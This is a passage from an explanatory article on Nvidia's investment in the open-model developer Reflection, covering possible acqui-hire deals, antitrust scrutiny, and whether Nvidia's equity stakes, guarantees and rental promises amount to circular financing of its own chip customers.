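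Reflection clearly needs more money or chips. Riley (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* that it has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $6.3 billion for computing through 2029 and the cloud provider Nebius another $1 billion. Its known fundraising comes to about $4.6 billion, and a larger Nvidia stake or a supply of chips would help close the gap. A full purchase would cost Nvidia far more. The spring funding round valued Reflection at about $27.5 billion including the new money, more than twice the price of Hugging Face, though Nvidia would not have to pay for the shares it already owns.

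An acqui-hire could be cheaper and quicker, but it is an odd fit for a developer of open models. Anyone, including Nvidia, can already use Beam under its Apache licence, so a paid technology licence would add only what Reflection has kept private, mainly its datasets and parts of its training system. Nvidia would be paying mostly for the staff.

### The Groq inquiry

An acqui-hire is appealing because it could avoid a long review. American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before a large acquisition and wait while officials decide whether to challenge it. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't trigger this requirement, even when the buyer gets most of what it wanted.

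Nvidia has already made a deal of this kind. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup that designs chips for running models, for a reported $20 billion. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, joined Nvidia along with other senior executives, while Groq stayed in business and kept running its cloud service.

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the deal showed "the American system working as designed". This presumably means the structure was lawful, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia chose it.

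The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law. Groq also designed chips that competed with Nvidia's main product, while Reflection makes models, a business Nvidia does not dominate. But a second acqui-hire during the inquiry would give investigators a pattern to examine, and it would come soon after Nvidia agreed to buy the main site for sharing open models. The Groq inquiry has therefore made the quickest way to hire Reflection's staff riskier, but it matters less for a chip supply agreement or a modest increase in Nvidia's stake.

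### Competing with customers, and with Reflection

When a business uses a free Nemotron model instead of a closed one, OpenAI, Anthropic or another Nvidia customer may lose a sale. Nvidia plays down the conflict. It reportedly does not intend Nemotron 4 to beat the most advanced closed models, and Huang said in March 2026 that open and closed models would grow together. When Nvidia launched Nemotron 3, it suggested developers send difficult tasks to a closed model and the rest to Nemotron.

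Closed-model companies would still lose revenue under that division of labour, because they also earn money from the routine tasks, and Nvidia was recommending it as a way to cut costs. The large customers' best response is to buy fewer Nvidia chips, and those that design their own are already preparing to do so. For now, demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so switching away from Nvidia would be hard, and Nvidia can risk annoying them. If supply catches up, Nvidia may prefer the leading American open model to be released under another company's name. This could be another reason to back Reflection, though no Nvidia executive has said so.

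The conflict with Reflection is more direct. Nvidia is designing Nemotron 4 for coding and office work by agents, and Reflection built Beam for coding and agents. Reflection needs companies and governments to pay for products and services built around its models, while Nvidia offers a free alternative and publishes much of the training data. Losing this competition would matter less to Nvidia than to Reflection, because both models need chips, which Nvidia sells.

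Reflection is still legally independent, and Nvidia's known stake of 10% or less does not give Nvidia control. But Nvidia was the largest investor in Reflection's October 2025 round, makes the chips Reflection trains on, leads a coalition building a rival model and has agreed to buy the site that distributes Reflection's weights. Supplying more chips or taking a larger stake would make Reflection more dependent on Nvidia but leave it a separate company. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the startup would lose much of its value as a second source of American models. A government that wanted to avoid relying on one foreign company might also question the benefit of getting both its chips and its model from Nvidia.

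An acqui-hire could leave Reflection with its name and computing contracts while the people who trained Beam moved to Nvidia to work on Nemotron. Users could keep using Beam under its existing licence in any of these cases, but Nvidia would decide whether Beam got a successor.

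## Is Nvidia paying its own customers to buy its chips?

Reflection trains on Nvidia GPUs, so some of Nvidia's $800 million was likely to come back to it as chip sales. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends money, directly or through others, on the supplier's products. The practice is usually legal. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny* (2026) explains the worry that purchases financed by the supplier don't show whether the buyer earns enough from its own customers to support the spending.

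Nvidia acknowledges that it funds some of its customers. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, it reported $17.5 billion of investments in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI model makers that buy its products directly or through cloud providers. People disagree about how much this matters, which depends partly on the kind of support Nvidia provides.

### Four kinds of support

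When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it can lose only what it paid. A loan is riskier for the customer than selling shares, because the customer has to repay it on schedule even if business is bad. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the customer defaults on a payment to someone else. Nvidia also promises some cloud companies that it will rent computing capacity they cannot sell to others, which makes buying chips safer for them.

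Nvidia described all of these except conventional loans in its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026:

| Support | When Nvidia loses money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stakes | The company's value falls | $42.4 billion of shares bought in six months |
| Time to pay for chips | The buyer does not pay | 90 days to a year, for some buyers with strong credit |
| Guarantees | A tenant defaults on its data-centre lease | Up to $108.5 billion |
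| Promises to rent unused capacity | A cloud company finds too few other customers | $36 billion |

The $36 billion is separate from the $29 billion of computing that Nvidia was renting for its own research. Nvidia now says this computing supports its open models and self-driving software.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a much larger figure, apparently by adding up every commitment in the report. More than half of that sum, $279 billion, is Nvidia's orders for memory and other supplies for its own products. These orders are a risk if chip sales fall, but they do not fund any customer.

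Reflection's $800 million was an equity stake, the simplest of the four.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller laboratories

The clearest example of a circular deal is a plan Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025, which never went ahead in its original form. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use, so each purchase would have brought OpenAI closer to the next payment. By January 2026 Huang was reportedly stressing that the plan was nonbinding and criticising OpenAI's business strategy in private. He called the report of friction "nonsense" and promised to "invest a great deal of money", according to *Nvidia CEO pushes back against report that his company’s $100B OpenAI investment*. In February OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion, and Huang said soon afterwards that the full $100 billion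 probably wouldn't happen.

In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's SB Energy is developing. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as buildings are completed, with the first expected in fiscal 2029, and it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

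In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia said in its results that Anthropic was expanding on Microsoft's cloud, "powered by NVIDIA systems". Anthropic had relied heavily on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so Nvidia was paying partly to win business from rivals. Anthropic received some of Nvidia's money in its February 2026 funding round.

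Nvidia has also backed many smaller laboratories. It told Poolside, which builds coding models, that it would invest as much as $1 billion in a $2 billion round, The Information reported, citing Bloomberg. Nvidia made that offer before the round closed, and $1 billion was the maximum, so the report doesn't show that it spent that much. Nvidia and its rival AMD were also both in talks to back Humans&, a laboratory founded by a former xAI researcher. Nvidia took part in a record 129 venture deals in the year to November 2026, up from 49 in 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026).

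### A wider set of customers

According to The Information, Nvidia makes the smaller deals because Huang wants more customers. OpenAI has promised to use AMD chips, and both OpenAI and Meta are designing their own, while new laboratories need GPUs from the day they start training.

This is how the journalists read Huang's motives, but he has come close to saying the same. In August 2026, Nvidia's results quoted him contrasting the previous year, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout", with a "golden age of new AI labs and startups" and a thriving supply of open models. He also reportedly told his finance team that summer that the big cloud providers planned to use other companies' chips.

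Nvidia's sales have become less concentrated. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The smaller buyers' purchases had nearly tripled in a year, raising their share of data-centre sales from about 31% to 44%. But much of Nvidia's help goes to these same buyers, so the figures don't show how much of the growth would have happened without it.

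### Where Reflection's money goes

According to 董's *英伟达重金力捧！“美版DeepSeek”即将发布开源模型*, Reflection rents its main training chips, GB300 GPUs at the Colossus 2 data centre, from SpaceX. The contract runs from July 2026 until 2029 and costs $150 million a month after an initial period of lower payments. After the first three months, either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Reflection's smaller contract with Nebius, signed in July, also lasts until 2029.

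The SpaceX contract is usually valued at up to $6.3 billion, which is exactly what 42 months at the full rate would cost. The total should be lower because the early months are cheaper. More importantly, the exit clause meant Reflection could have left after about six months having paid less than $900 million, so its firm commitment to SpaceX was not much larger than Nvidia's investment.

Nvidia's $800 million would cover about 5.3 months of payments to SpaceX at the full rate. But particular dollars can't be traced, and Reflection had been spending for nine months before the contract began. Nvidia supplied about 17% of the $4.6 billion Reflection is known to have raised. If the payments drew on each investor's money in proportion, about $26 million of each $150 million monthly payment would have come from Nvidia.

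None of that rent goes directly to Nvidia, which makes its money when a data-centre owner buys the chips. SpaceX had to install the GB300s before Reflection could use them, so Nvidia had probably already made that sale. Reflection's rent helps Nvidia indirectly, by giving SpaceX income and a reason to buy more chips. Rentals lead to chip purchases more directly at a company like Nebius, which mainly rents out GPUs and buys more as it signs customers.

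Nvidia has also invested in both companies that rent computing power to Reflection, SpaceX and Nebius. It was an investor in xAI, which built Colossus 2. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 in exchange for SpaceX shares, so Nvidia should own some of those shares unless it has sold them. In March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius. Nvidia has therefore funded both Reflection and Nebius, and it also sells Nebius its chips.

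### Does the money make demand look larger than it is?

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks so. "True end demand is ridiculously small," he wrote on X in November 2025, and almost all the customers were funded by their dealers. The short seller Jim Chanos asked why the sellers kept subsidising the buyers if demand for compute was supposed to be infinite.

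Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has since given an answer of sorts. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* reports her argument that AI clouds and model makers "are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles support". A young company may have plenty of customers but too little credit to persuade a landlord to sign a 20-year lease. A guarantee from Nvidia would then let it meet real demand. This is plausible for a cloud company with a full order book, but less convincing for a laboratory that has few sales and pays for compute mainly with investors' money, as was true of Reflection until at least October 2026.

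Nvidia had replied to Burry and other critics more directly in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said that its investments were small, at about 3% of its revenue over the first nine months of that fiscal year, and that the companies it backed earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. Huang made a similar point in January 2026, after Nvidia invested in the cloud company CoreWeave. He called the charge of circular financing ridiculous, saying Nvidia provided only a small part of the money such companies had to raise.

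The memo's figures were fair when Nvidia sent it, but they are now badly out of date. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, or 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. In the same period a year earlier, it spent $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of revenue. The new total covers all share purchases, including those in companies that buy few or no chips, and customers spend some of the money on staff or other suppliers. The share of sales that Nvidia could have funded this way in those months is therefore well below 24%, though it is no longer small.

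Burry's claim is also wrong as stated, because more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales go to the largest cloud and internet companies, which are very profitable and don't need Nvidia's money. Some of what they buy serves OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to pay does depend on investors, but that supports a narrower claim than "almost all".

Nvidia had more wafers and memory on order than it needed because the big clouds planned to use other chips, according to Dina's account of the Journal's reporting. This is the most awkward evidence for Nvidia, and it comes from inside the company. Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School argues that Nvidia's support makes the underlying demand hard to assess (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*). She has a point if Nvidia was financing smaller buyers partly to sell surplus chips. Yet in October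 Huang told a group of smaller cloud companies, "I don't even need you guys," and said Elon Musk would take all the capacity. He may have been bargaining, since he wanted them to make their own customers pay upfront.

The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but so far this adds little evidence that Nvidia is paying its own customers to buy its chips. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and that neither Reuters nor the New York Times could say which accounting issues it covers. Both pointed to a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, which has no obvious connection to financing customers.

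Reflection is too small to distort Nvidia's sales. Its contracts with SpaceX and Nebius are worth at most about $7.3 billion over three and a half years. Even if all of that money reached Nvidia, it would equal about 6% of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in during the October quarter alone. The criticism applies to Reflection only as one of many similar deals. Huang's defence doesn't fit Reflection well either, because Nvidia provided 40% of the October 2025 round, which is not a small part.

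### Lucent, and losses that arrive together

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment. In the late 1990s Lucent lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of such financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of these companies went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them, including Winstar, to which Lucent had offered up to $2 billion of credit. Lucent lost its loans to the bankrupt companies as well as their future orders, and its shares lost almost all their value.

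Nvidia wrote in the 2025 memo that, "unlike Lucent," it did not rely on vendor financing to grow its revenue. It had a good case then, because it mostly bought shares, which a struggling startup doesn't have to repay, and it disclosed only one guarantee, with a maximum cost of $860 million. Nine months later, the maximum cost of its guarantees was $108.5 billion. Guarantees and promises to rent capacity now total about 40% of Nvidia's revenue over the past four quarters, a larger share than Lucent's financing in 2000. Kress's description of customers that outgrow their credit also fits many of Lucent's customers.

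But Nvidia is much stronger than Lucent was. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter (Nvidia), and most of the Ohio guarantee would fall due, if ever, over decades. Kress estimated that each generation of chips at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, a single generation would earn more than the whole guarantee could cost. She also said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). Nvidia would therefore owe little if OpenAI failed early, because few phases would have started. If OpenAI failed after filling the site, Nvidia would already have sold the chips.

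The harder problem is that Nvidia's losses would tend to come together. In a slump, its shares in AI companies would fall, tenants would default on leases it had guaranteed, and cloud companies would call on it to rent their idle capacity. Orders for new chips would shrink, but Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers, to whom its commitments had reached $390 billion by October. Peddie warns that Nvidia is increasingly exposed to its customers' finances. Selling chips seized from failed borrowers might not help much. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors already value the chips below Nvidia's own estimates. Selling many used GPUs at once would push prices down further.

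In spring 2026 Kress reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued its guarantees, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals. She became interim chief executive when Huang resigned on 12 November, and told analysts five days later that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Huang returned on 23 November. An executive at a Taiwanese chip-packaging company expects him to honour his earlier promises, but Washington to introduce new rules on such financing.

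This criticism barely applies to the Reflection investment. Nvidia could lose the $800 million it invested, a little more than one day's profit at the October quarter's rate, but it has no known obligation to pay Reflection's rent. If Reflection collapsed or used its right to leave Colossus 2, SpaceX would have to find another tenant. Losing Reflection as a tenant would affect Nvidia only through its shares in SpaceX and any orders SpaceX then cut.

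### Prices and rivals

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 on fears that deals among a few AI companies were artificially propping up the boom, including valuations. Nvidia can profit from the chips a startup uses as well as from a rise in the startup's shares, so it can afford to pay more for those shares than an ordinary investor can. Other investors may also treat Nvidia's presence as a sign of quality. The 129 venture deals Nvidia joined made up 27% of the value of all venture deals worldwide. That figure includes other investors' money, but it shows how widely Nvidia could influence startup prices.

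The valuation criticism fits Reflection better than the other criticisms. Nvidia was the largest investor in the October round, which raised Reflection's valuation nearly fifteenfold. The valuation may have been fair, since the switch to open models could justify some increase, ten other investors accepted the price, and later investors paid far more. But Nvidia, unlike the other investors, had a reason to tolerate a high price.

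Nvidia also benefits on paper when startup prices rise. It records its private holdings at cost until a comparable share sale sets a new price, then adjusts their value. By July 2026 its unrealised gains on private companies had reached $9.1 billion, up from $661 million a year earlier.

The remaining charge is that Nvidia's money shuts out rival chipmakers. Andre Barlow, an antitrust lawyer, told Reuters in September 2025 that the OpenAI plan could strengthen Nvidia's hold on the market and make it harder for AMD to grow. The Ohio agreement supports his view, because Nvidia obtained near-exclusive use of a 4.25-gigawatt site in exchange for its guarantee. AMD responded in kind in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD, in stages, if OpenAI bought enough of its GPUs. A chip startup without AMD's resources could not make that offer.

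Nvidia's investment in Reflection has no known exclusivity clause, and anyone may adapt Beam to run on other chips. Reflection depends on Nvidia mostly because its rental contracts are for Nvidia hardware until 2029 and its engineers have tuned software to that hardware. If Nvidia supplied Reflection with chips, as the two companies discussed in October 2026, Reflection would have even less reason to try AMD's.
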